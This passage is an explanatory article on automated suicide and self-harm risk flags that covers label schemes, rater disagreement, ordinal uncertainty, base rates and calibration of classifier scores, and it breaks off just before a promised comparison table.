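# Uncertainty and human referral in automated mental-health risk flags

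## What an automated risk flag says and what it leaves out

An automated mental-health risk flag is a mark that software puts on a message, or on its writer's account, when the text may show a risk of suicide or self-harm. The text can be a forum post, a search or a conversation with a chatbot. Some flags only display a helpline number. Others send the message to a reviewer (any person who checks flags, clinician or not) or start a process that can end in a call to a parent or an ambulance. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports that a California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) with evidence-based methods and to refer users who express it to crisis services.

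### From a message to a response

Late one evening, a student might type to a chatbot they use for coursework, "I'm worn out and I can't see the point of any of this." The student may be complaining about a statistics module, or the message may be a sign of something worse.

A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gives the message a score between 0 and 1. The score rises as the text more closely resembles the self-harm examples in the training data. A score of 0.33 can be read as a 33% chance that the student is in danger only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 33% of messages scored 0.33 come from students who are in danger.

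Thresholds then turn the score into a risk level. Krishnan and colleagues used cutoffs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 to divide self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service, which developers use to screen text, into four levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. The student's score of 0.33 falls under "Ideation", which they pair with direct engagement, safety planning with the person and a scheduled follow-up. A score of 0.36 would have fallen under "Behavior", for which the response is a prompt clinical evaluation. The researchers set the cutoffs by eye from a plot of the scores and found that no fixed threshold cleanly separated neighbouring levels.

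Products in daily use have the same problem. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that when ChatGPT failed to block harmful content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity. The company said it was tuning the thresholds.

A reviewer sees the word "Ideation" but not the 0.33 score, the fact that the message fell just below a threshold, or the statistics module.

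### Three things that people call risk

People use "risk" for three different quantities, and a label seldom makes clear which one its makers meant. Severity is how serious the risk expressed in a text is on a stated clinical scale. Urgency is whether someone should act tonight, this week or not at all. The chance of a later attempt or death is a forecast about a person, and it can be checked only through follow-up over weeks or years. For example, if a man who is now well describes an attempt he survived ten years ago, what he wrote is high in severity but not urgent.

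Most text labels for severity come from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, a clinical questionnaire that researchers at three American universities developed for treatment trials. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) describes the full version, which ranks suicidal thoughts in five steps: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. Separate parts cover the intensity of the thoughts, any suicidal behaviour, and the medical harm of any attempt. A shorter screening version, described in Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, has two to six plain questions, depending on the answers, and people without mental-health training can ask them. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for what to do next. Under the screener's general guidelines, risk is low if the person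 reports only a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide, moderate if they report thoughts that include a method but no intent, and high if they report intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour.

So a moderate rating on the screener means that somebody asked about intent and the person said no. A classifier that reads a post has only what the writer volunteered, and a writer who doesn't mention intent hasn't denied it.

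Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021) adapted the clinical scale for Reddit in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS*. They noticed that people often describe past suicidal thoughts to comfort someone else, and that the clinical categories would count these people as having ideation. They added a "Supportive" category, and an "Indicator" category for people who use the language of risk without expressing a wish to harm themselves. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models, still has models sort Reddit users by the adapted labels. Its definition of ideation includes preoccupation with a lost job or a chronic illness, which is broader than any of the screener's questions.

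*PsyGUARD* (2024), a paper on risk detection in online counselling, lists two other schemes, a four-level scale (no, low, moderate and severe risk) and a plain yes or no. So "moderate" in one scheme may not match the middle level of another, even if raters agree on each text. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to establish how accurate and reliable automated C-SSRS ratings are.

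Severity, urgency and outcome can diverge even when a trained interviewer asks the questions. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department, where staff screened them on arrival. The department admitted 28.3% of the patients whose answers indicated low risk, 29.6% of those at moderate risk and 50.9% of those at high risk. A moderate rating therefore made almost no difference to the decision to admit compared with a low one, presumably because clinicians relied on other things they knew about the patient.

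The researchers also checked the national register of deaths. Each step up the five-step severity scale was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of dying by suicide within a week. But for every cut-off they tried, at most 1.2% of the patients at or above it died by suicide during follow-up. The best cut-off, suicidal thoughts with a method or worse, identified only 41.4% of those who died by suicide within the year.

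A label on a post is even further removed from the outcome. Krishnan and colleagues state that each of their labels is one psychiatrist's rating of a single piece of writing, made without an interview, history or outcome data. They warn readers not to infer anything about what later happened to the people who wrote the posts.

### A confident moderate rating is not an uncertain one

Many classifiers give a probability for each level instead of one score. Suppose that a classifier's output for one message, over low, moderate and high in that order, is (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and for another message (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). Number the levels 1, 2 and 3 and take the average of each:

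- 0.05 × 1 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2
- 0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2

The average level is "moderate" for both messages, and so is the median. That is a fair summary of the concentrated output but a misleading one of the split output, where moderate is the least likely of the three levels. A reviewer who reads "moderate" will picture someone with suicidal thoughts and no intent, while the split probabilities point, with even odds, to either someone who needs nothing urgent or someone who may need help tonight. Reporting the most probable level instead does not fix this, because low and high tie, and which one appears may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the levels.

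Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.10 for the concentrated output and 0.90 for the split one. Entropy, the more common measure of uncertainty in machine learning, rises as probability spreads over more levels. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025) object that entropy ignores the order of the levels. An output of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), with most of its probability on low and moderate, has exactly the same entropy as the split output, although confusing adjacent levels matters much less than confusing low with high. Its variance is 0.43, less than half that of the split output. Haas and Hüllermeier acknowledge that variance also has a weakness, because it treats the step from low to moderate as equal to the step from moderate to high. A clinical scale doesn't guarantee that these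 steps are equal.

Even a confident "moderate" can mislead, because some training methods produce it when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the evidence leaves all three levels equally likely, and training penalises a model by how many levels its prediction is from the truth. Putting all the probability on moderate gives an average penalty of two thirds of a level, compared with a full level for putting it all on either end. The model therefore learns to put all its probability on moderate for the texts whose evidence least favours any one level. Haas and Hüllermeier recommend cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest, on average, when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Buyers would be wise to ask which penalty the developer used before trusting a confident middle rating.

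### Two sources of uncertainty

The split output can arise in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is ambiguity in the text. The student's message fits both exhaustion with a course and despair, so even a perfect reader with no other information would hesitate. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Haas and Hüllermeier describe it as irreducible, which is true as long as the input stays the same. In a conversation, someone can add to the input by asking the student what she meant.

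The other source of uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. A classifier may fail to interpret a teenager's slang, or a dialect that rarely appears in its training data, even when a friend would easily understand it. More training data or a better model would help, as would a reviewer who speaks the dialect.

A common way to tell the two apart is to train several models on the same task and compare their outputs. If every model gives (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), they agree that the text is ambiguous. But suppose half of them give (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) and the other half (0.05, 0.10, 0.85). The average is still (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and the variance is still 0.90, but only 0.26 of that variance comes from uncertainty within each model. The remaining 0.64 comes from disagreement between models, which suggests that the training data did not settle how to read such a message.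 Averaging the outputs hides this disagreement, just as the word "moderate" hides the split. Models trained on the same data can also all be wrong together, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

### The scale of the problem

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. It warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved. They describe what people write, not how many will attempt suicide. The 0.15% share amounts to 1.2 million people a week, based on roughly 800 million users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health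 conversations*, or over 1.35 million, based on 900 million users, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*.

A share that small affects how likely any flag is to be correct. The table assumes 200,000 users, OpenAI's 0.15% share, and a hypothetical classifier that correctly classifies 90% of the people whose conversations contain explicit indicators and 99% of everyone else.

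| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators present | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No explicit indicators | 1,997 | 197,703 | 199,700 |
| All users | 2,267 | 197,733 | 200,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the condition, here 300 in 200,000. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 270 of 300, or 90%. The other 30 people are misses. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system leaves unflagged, here 99%. The other 1%, or 1,997 people, are false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 270 of 2,267, or about 12%. So despite its high sensitivity and specificity, the classifier is wrong about seven of every eight people it flags. OpenAI likewise compares its own detection to a test for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to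 catch a useful share of the real cases.

Scaled up to 900 million users, the invented classifier would flag about ten million people a week and miss 135,000. No clinical staff could read that many flags, so most will get either an automatic response or a quick look from a reviewer. It is an open question whether that reviewer should see only a risk level, the probabilities behind it, or also whether the uncertainty comes from the text or from the model. The user might need a different statement, or a question instead, and a parent or an emergency dispatcher might need other information. Somebody also has to decide what happens to the student whose message was rated "moderate" because low and high risk were equally likely, and whether software may make that decision.

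## How raters and classifiers handle the middle of the scale

Developers train a risk classifier on texts that people have already labelled, then score it by how often it reproduces such labels on new texts. Raters seldom know what later happened to the writer, so the "true" level of a text is the level they chose, which depends on their instructions and the rule for merging their answers. When raters waver over a message like the student's, the merged label usually doesn't show it.

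### Three labelling schemes

In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) collected posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts and people worried about someone else. Their raters sorted the forum's users into no, low, moderate and severe risk. In *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) used the data for a competition between research teams. Gaur and colleagues rated Reddit users on their five levels adapted from the C-SSRS. SASI, a classifier that can decline to give a rating, was later trained on this data. Krishnan and colleagues kept four of the five level names but rated single posts instead of users.

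| | CLPsych 2019 | Gaur and colleagues | Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | A user | A user | A post |
| Levels, lowest first | No, low, moderate, severe risk | Supportive, Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt | Indicator, Ideation, Behavior, Attempt |
| Raters | 4 experts for 245 users; crowd workers for 865 | 4 psychiatrists for 500 users | 1 psychiatrist for 516 posts; 2 more for 20 of them |
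| Agreement between raters | 0.81 (experts), 0.55 (crowd workers) | 0.79 in pairs, 0.69 for all four | 0.94 to 0.96 on the 20 posts |

An agreement score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. The figures in the last column come from a more lenient formula than the others.

A reviewer learns different things from a label on a user and a label on a post. In the CLPsych scheme, a user gets the highest level that any batch of their posts received, and raters were instructed never to lower a rating because a later post sounded better. The label therefore records the user's worst moment, but someone answering a live conversation needs to know how the person is now. Krishnan and colleagues chose single posts because a moderation service also scores one message at a time. Raters may also agree more easily on posts. When Gaur's four psychiatrists rated individual posts instead of whole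 users, their pairwise agreement rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

Datasets can define the same level names differently. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) uses a dataset with the same four level names as Krishnan's. Its "Indicator" level covers posts with no explicit mention of suicide, and its "Ideation" level requires an explicit mention. Krishnan's "Ideation" includes hopelessness and emotional exhaustion. The student who is worn out and can't see the point would probably be labeled Indicator in the first dataset and Ideation in Krishnan's. Two companies that measure suicidal ideation to comply with SB 243, the California chatbot law, could therefore count her differently.

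A clinician can also misread the label names. Pokrywka and colleagues compare the dataset's labels with psychiatric usage, in which planning is part of ideation and "behavior" means an act of self-harm with intent to die. In the dataset, a plan alone is enough for the "Behavior" label, so a psychiatrist who sees that word on a flag may think the person has already acted.

The top level has a similar problem. *RSD-15K* (2025), a large set of labelled Reddit posts, gives the "Attempt" label to any post that mentions a past attempt, however the writer feels now. Krishnan's rubric also counts past attempts and treats this level as a psychiatric emergency. Taken literally, the rubric would send an emergency response to a man who is now well and writing about an attempt he made ten years ago.

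### Raters agree most at the ends

Shing and colleagues asked four specialists in suicide assessment to rate 245 users independently, then combined their ratings using a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability. Crowd workers recruited through an online task platform rated the same users. Comparing the two sets of ratings at each risk level shows where the crowd workers made mistakes.

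| Experts' merged rating | Users | Crowd workers gave the same level | Gave a lower level | Gave a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 29 (81%) | – | 7 |
| Low | 50 | 13 (26%) | 11 | 26 |
| Moderate | 115 | 47 (41%) | 17 | 51 |
| Severe | 44 | 34 (77%) | 10 | – |

Crowd workers agreed with the experts about four times in five at the ends of the scale, but only about a third of the time in the middle. Most of their mistakes in the middle were ratings that were too high. Shing and colleagues consider this the better kind of error when a flag leads only to a closer look, but it is harder to defend if a "severe" rating triggers a call to the police.

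The experts also disagreed in the middle of the scale, mainly about low risk. Two of them used a detailed rubric, and the other two had only the definitions of the levels and their own training. The pair with the rubric rated 58 users as low risk, but the other pair rated only 16 of those users as low risk and 34 as moderate. At moderate and severe, the second pair agreed with the first on nearly 80% of users. Overall agreement was 0.81 despite the wide disagreement about low risk.

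Accuracy is lower in the middle of the scale partly because a rater can err in either direction there. Suppose a rater goes one level too high 10% of the time and one level too low 10% of the time, wherever such a level exists. The rater will be right 90% of the time at the two ends and 80% of the time in between. The crowd workers showed a much larger gap.

The wording of the levels probably explains some of the rest. Raters were to choose "severe" if they believed the person was at high risk of an attempt in the near future, and "moderate" if they saw "indications that there could be a genuine risk". The definition of "moderate" is partly about the rater's own doubt. A rater who suspects a severe case but isn't sure has good reason to pick moderate, and so does a rater who is certain the risk is middling. The data can therefore mix confident moderate ratings with uncertain ones before anyone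 trains a classifier.

### What the competition scores measure

The CLPsych competition ranked teams by macro F1. F1 measures how well a system does on one level, and it falls with both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + missed + wrongly included)

The crowd workers correctly identified 13 low-risk users, missed 37 and wrongly labelled 13 others as low risk, so their F1 for low risk was 26 ÷ 76, or 0.34. Their F1 was 0.70 for no risk, 0.49 for moderate and 0.49 for severe. Their macro F1, the plain average over the four levels, was 0.50. Macro F1 gives rare and common levels equal weight, so a system can't earn a good score by ignoring a rare level.

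A system can rank well on accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, while failing on an entire risk level. Twelve teams entered the task of rating users from their SuicideWatch posts. The team with the highest accuracy, 59%, did not identify a single low-risk user correctly and scored 0.065 on moderate risk. Four other teams also got every low-risk user wrong. The winner by macro F1 scored 0.48 overall, with 0.74 for no risk, 0.24 for low, 0.40 for moderate and 0.54 for severe. Zirikly and colleagues note that most systems, like the crowd workers, too often rated moderate-risk users as severe.

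This competition treated crowd workers' ratings as the correct answers in both training and testing. The organisers expected expert ratings to be closer to the truth, but chose the crowd's partly because they would be easier to collect again for a future competition. Swapping the truth and the prediction doesn't change F1, so the merged ratings of Shing's four experts, marked against the crowd's, would have scored 0.50 on the 245 users that both groups rated. The winning system scored 0.48 on other users, which is barely lower. A score near 0.5 may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the software.

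### *Beyond the Flag*

Krishnan and colleagues (2026) collected 516 SuicideWatch posts by hand during one week in May 2026. Instead of using crowd workers, they had one co-author, the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim, rate every post. He rated 127 as Indicator, 54 as Ideation, 123 as Behavior and 212 as Attempt. Those proportions do not represent the forum, because the researchers looked for posts that seemed to belong to levels with too few examples.

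The researchers then compared OpenAI's moderation service with language models instructed to rate each post by clinical criteria. They tested the service with both the fixed cutoffs described earlier and a weighted combination of three scores. They also trained several older kinds of classifier on the posts.

Besides macro F1, they reported quadratic-weighted kappa, which takes the order of the levels into account by counting an error of one level as 1, two levels as 4 and three levels as 9. It then compares the total with what chance would produce. The crowd workers' errors in Shing's data add up to 212. Shuffling the same ratings among the users at random would give about 533, so the kappa is 1 − 212 ÷ 533, or 0.60. Kappa can be this high even when raters are wrong about half of the users, as the crowd workers were, if most errors are between neighbouring levels.

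The table gives selected results. The first row is calculated from the label counts, for a program that rates every post as Attempt without reading it.

| Method | F1 for high risk (Behavior or Attempt) | Macro F1 on four levels | Weighted kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every post rated Attempt | 0.787 | 0.146 | 0 | 41% |
| OpenAI moderation, fixed cutoffs | 0.850 | 0.377 | 0.567 | 50% |
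| OpenAI moderation, weighted scores | 0.860 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 49% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.858 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 with clinical instructions | 0.789 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with clinical instructions | 0.855 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with clinical instructions | 0.836 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 59% |

Because 65% of the posts were high risk, a program that labels every post high risk scores 0.787 on the split between low and high risk. The moderation service scored 0.860, only 0.073 more, and seven of the twelve set-ups with prompted language models scored below the program. When posts were sorted into four risk levels, the service's best score fell to 0.395, while the best language model scored 0.562. Resampling the posts gave ranges of 0.354 to 0.439 for the service and 0.519 to 0.599 for the language model, so the choice of posts alone is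 unlikely to explain the gap.

The service made most of its errors in the middle of the scale. With weighted scores, it classified 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts as Attempt. More than half of the people who needed a prompt evaluation, and nearly four in ten of those who needed safety planning and a follow-up appointment, would have received an emergency response.

Ideation was the hardest level for the moderation service and for every language model, with F1 between 0.15 and 0.32. The word-frequency classifier never predicted Ideation, yet it had the second-highest accuracy in the study. Similarly, the most accurate CLPsych team ignored low risk. A buyer who asks only for a product's accuracy could end up with a system that never uses the level most relevant to the student. Asking for F1 by level would reveal this.

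Showing Claude Haiku 4.5 some labelled examples raised its weighted kappa from 0.70 to 0.77 but left macro F1 almost unchanged. Asking it to reason step by step before answering lowered macro F1 to 0.435. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher of two adjacent levels when in doubt raised its macro F1 slightly, from 0.508 to 0.526, and gave the best Ideation score of all. With that instruction, however, "Behavior" may mean either clear signs of active planning or doubt between Ideation and Behavior, and a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell which.

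Kim wrote the rubric, labelled the posts and wrote the instructions for the language models, so a model that follows his instructions has an advantage in matching his labels. He could not have tailored the rubric or the instructions to the labels, because he wrote both before he rated any posts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rubric, since the language models had a clinical rubric and the moderation service did not. Krishnan and colleagues propose next giving the same models a prompt that names the scale without defining its levels. Until someone does this, their claim that clinical wording closes the gap is plausible but unproven. They also concede that choosing the moderation service's cutoffs from data instead of by eye could raise its scores.

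Two psychiatrists from Kim's own department checked his ratings by rating 20 randomly chosen posts without seeing his answers. The other 496 labels rest on his judgment alone. Each pair of raters differed on two or three of the 20 posts, never by more than one level. But a random 20 posts would include only about two that Kim had rated as Ideation, so the check shows almost nothing about the level on which every prompted model did worst.

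All the posts also came from a forum about suicide, so even the low-risk ones were about suicide, and the study included no ordinary messages, such as ones about statistics modules. The study shows how well software orders posts by severity once they are known to concern suicide, but not how often the software would flag a student who is merely tired. Without outcome data, it also can't show whether people with higher ratings came to more harm.

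### Is the middle hard, or only rare?

Low risk was the rarest level in the CLPsych data, and Ideation was the rarest in Krishnan's. A classifier tends to do badly on a level with few examples, wherever that level sits on the scale. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the middle is not always weakest. Its main model did worst on Attempt, which was the rarest level, with 114 of the 1,635 posts.

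Rarity can't explain the large differences in scores between levels of nearly equal size. Krishnan's data have 127 Indicator posts and 123 Behavior posts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 on Indicator and 0.47 on Behavior. The CLPsych training data have 127 users at no risk and 113 at moderate risk, and the winning system scored 0.74 on no risk and 0.40 on moderate risk. Rarity also can't explain why crowd workers matched the experts on only 41% of moderate-risk users, the largest group. Collecting more middle cases would therefore help, but probably not enough.

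Shelat and colleagues also found that inconsistent labels limit how well any classifier can score. Their data contain 163 pairs of nearly identical posts, and in about one pair in 15, the two posts carry different risk labels. A classifier that gives both posts the same label must get one of them wrong. The researchers caution that such pairs are not typical of the data, so the figure can't be used to work out the highest possible score.

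### Voting the disagreement away

Most datasets don't record rater disagreement. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* used a majority vote to label each of 1,200 posts. The *RSD-15K* project had its raters work through 500 posts a day and corrected the errors of anyone whose accuracy fell below 95%. This removes careless mistakes, but it can also remove reasonable disagreement, because any label that differs from the reference answer counts as an error.

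*SuiChat-CN* (2026), a study of risk in Chinese group chats, goes further by excluding conversations on which ratings diverged too much. Seventeen language models rated 11,189 conversations on six levels, and the researchers kept only the 7,148 (64%) on which at least two thirds of the valid ratings agreed. They used the rest for neither training nor testing. When Krishnan and colleagues tested their methods on sentences written by a clinician, they similarly dropped the one group that the clinician had designed to be undecidable. The language models' weighted kappa rose to between 0.80 and 0.90 on the remaining 405 sentences. Both studies' test results therefore leave out the messages on which a flag most needs to indicate uncertainty.

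Clinicians disagree about responses as well as risk levels. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide, other mental health problems and emotional reliance were desirable. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they had found half of the replies desirable, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and their scores would be 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians rated the chatbot's replies rather than the users' risk, but Krishnan and colleagues describe their own labels as a proxy for how intense a response should be, so disagreement about the right response matters here too.

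### Keeping the spread of ratings

The alternative is to keep every rating. Suppose four clinicians read a message, and two choose Ideation and two choose Behavior. A rule that breaks ties upward records Behavior, and training then pushes the classifier to assign all its probability to that level. A soft label records the split as (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) over the four levels. Under cross-entropy loss, the classifier does best by predicting those same probabilities.

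*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people disagree for good reasons, the spread of their answers is the truth about the text, and a single winning label discards part of that truth. This idea has begun to affect how researchers score software. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) describes a competition, Learning with Disagreements, that scores systems on how closely they reproduce the full spread of ratings instead of the majority vote.

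Most evidence on the benefits comes from other subjects. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on texts labelled for emotions by raters. Soft labels brought the model's probabilities much closer to the raters' spread, while F1 stayed about the same. Soft labels therefore add little for a team that only wants the most likely label. They would be much more useful for flags that include a measure of uncertainty, if the result carries over to suicide risk, which the study did not test.

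Raters also disagree because they are tired or have vague instructions. Shing's two experts with the detailed rubric agreed at 0.84, against 0.77 for the two without it, so better instructions can reduce some of the disagreement. It makes sense to improve the rubric first and record whatever disagreement remains. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery* concludes from earlier research that disagreement among language models cannot stand in for disagreement among people, so replacing clinicians with a panel of models would not solve the problem.

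A few raters give only a rough estimate of how divided clinicians are. If clinicians in general were evenly divided between two levels for a message, four of them would split two against two only 37.5% of the time. They would all choose the same level 12.5% of the time, making the message look clear. Training on many messages can average out some of this noise, but a dataset with one rater, like most of Krishnan's, contains no disagreement to learn from.

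The spread of clinicians' ratings does not measure the chance of harm. Four clinicians who all choose "moderate" can all be wrong about what the person will do. A flag based on soft labels could accurately report that about half of clinicians would rate a message as Ideation and half as Behavior, but this would not mean that the writer has a 50% chance of an attempt.

That more modest statement would still help a reviewer. In Krishnan's rubric, the line between Ideation and Behavior depends largely on whether the person has thought about a method or has access to one, so a reviewer who sees a split between those two levels knows what to find out next. The statement would also distinguish common doubt, between neighboring levels, from the dangerous kind, between the ends of the scale. Shing's two pairs of experts differed on 76 of the 245 users, but only five of those differences spanned more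 than one level, and none ran from no risk to severe. If experts seldom split between the ends of the scale, a classifier that does may be unable to judge the case, and its output should not be reported as "moderate".

A one-level difference between ratings can matter if it crosses the threshold for urgency. CLPsych counts users at moderate or severe risk as urgent, and the two pairs of experts disagreed about urgency for 39 of the 245 users (16%). In most of those cases, one pair rated the user low risk and the other moderate. Shing's data include four independent expert ratings for each user, which would allow a small first test of whether a classifier can predict which users experts will disagree about.

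## Base rates, calibration and the dispute over risk categories

A reviewer who sees "0.80" beside a flagged message can't tell whether it refers to how clinicians would rate the text, to a later suicide attempt or to a death by suicide. Deaths by suicide are so rare that even a good forecast of one will usually be a low probability. A developer who wants to state a probability has to name one outcome and the period it covers, then check the scores against what happened.

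### How the base rate limits a flag

If one million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are cases, the hypothetical classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1,350 of the cases and 9,985 of the other 998,500 people. About 12% of its flags are correct, as in the smaller example.

Odds, the ratio of cases to non-cases, give the same answer more quickly. Before screening, the odds are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. The classifier flags 90% of cases and 1% of non-cases, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. Statisticians call this multiplier the positive likelihood ratio. The odds become 90 to 666, which is again a probability of about 12%.

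For half of the flags to be correct, the multiplier would have to be 666. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would then have to flag only one in every 740 non-cases. If a vendor rounds specificity to "99%", a buyer can't tell whether the product comes close.

Among the 988,665 people without a flag, 150 are cases, or about one in 6,600. That rate is far below the one in 667 before screening, but a company that treats "not flagged" as "safe" will overlook all 150.

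The 12% is also an average over everyone the classifier flags. Someone with a very high score is more likely to be a case than someone who scores barely above the threshold. The developer needs calibrated scores to give each person a separate figure.

### Comparing scores with frequencies

To test calibration, a developer groups labelled messages by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its messages that are cases. The table shows invented results for 1,000 messages.

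| Scores | Messages | Average score | Cases | Share that are cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 14 | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 0.30 | 15 | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 16 | 40% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 30 | 0.90 | 18 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the average score along the bottom and the share of cases up the side. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All five points here fall below it, so the classifier overstates the risk throughout.

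Expected calibration error turns the diagram into one number. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compute it as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group counting in proportion to its size. Applied to the table, it is:

0.70 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.096

The average error of about 10 percentage points understates the error where a service is most likely to act. The gap is 30 points in every group above 0.4, but the 700 low-scoring messages bring the average down. A program that gave every chatbot user a probability of 0.15% would have an expected calibration error of zero if 0.15% of users were cases, but it could not distinguish cases from other users.

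The Brier score also penalises that kind of uselessness. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a case counts as 1 and a non-case as 0, so lower is better. A message with a score of 0.90 adds 0.01 if it is a case and 0.81 if it isn't. If every message had its group's average score, the table's Brier score would be 0.077. Giving all 1,000 messages the base rate of 7.9% would lower it to 0.073. So although the classifier ranks the messages well, its scores are worse as probabilities than the same figure for every message, regardless of its text. Replacing each score with the share of cases in its group would reduce the Brier score to 0.057.

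Researchers often report only how well a model ranks people. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is no evidence that a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of being a case.

### Correcting the scores

A developer can often fix bad calibration without retraining the classifier, by fitting a conversion rule on labelled messages that the classifier hasn't seen. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. A common version works on the natural logarithm of the odds:

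new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 0.86 and *b* = −1.47, the rule turns the table's 0.90 into 0.60 and its 0.30 into 0.10, which match the observed shares. But it turns 0.70 into 0.32, and 40% of that group were cases. Two numbers can't fit every group, but a developer needs relatively few labelled cases to estimate them.

Isotonic regression assumes only that messages with higher scores are never less likely to be cases, and it fits a series of rising steps. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a smaller share of cases than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined share. The shares in the table already rise, so the corrected scores would be 2%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. With few cases, the steps can reflect chance variation. The 40% comes from 16 cases among 40 messages, and another sample could easily give 30% or 50%.

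Temperature scaling suits classifiers that give a probability for each risk level. It divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) into (0.16, 0.68, 0.16). The most likely level stays the same, so a classifier that rates too many moderate-risk users as severe, as most systems in the CLPsych competition did, will still make that error, but with less confidence.

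### When the share of cases changes

Scores that are calibrated on one population can be badly wrong on another. Developers often train and test on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, because a natural sample would contain too few cases. Suppose that the scores are calibrated on such a set and that a message scores 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. On the live service, only 2% of messages are cases. To correct the score, multiply its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

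4 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.50 ÷ 0.50) = 0.082

Odds of 0.082 are a probability of about 7.5%. If only 0.15% of messages were cases, the same score of 0.80 would mean a probability of 0.6%. Even a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of only 67% at a base rate of 2%, and 13% at a base rate of 0.15%.

The formula assumes that only the proportion of cases has changed, and that cases and non-cases each look as they did in the test set. That assumption would be wrong for a classifier trained on Krishnan's posts and used in a general chatbot. Even the posts at the lowest risk level came from a forum about suicide, while chatbot users also paste in song lyrics, write crime fiction and complain about statistics modules. The formula gives a first estimate, and the developer then has to check it on labelled messages from the service itself.

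### A test set that is half crises

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters for a real product. They tested a filter from the health technology company Verily, which prompts a language model to detect messages about suicide, self-harm, abuse, psychosis and other crises. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and hold equity in it.

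The researchers tested Verily's filter on 1,800 messages written by language models and 794 messages from a dataset that NVIDIA had released for work on safety filters. Half the messages in each set were crises. The researchers then calculated what the measured error rates would imply if crises were rarer. The table compares Verily's filter with OpenAI's moderation service.

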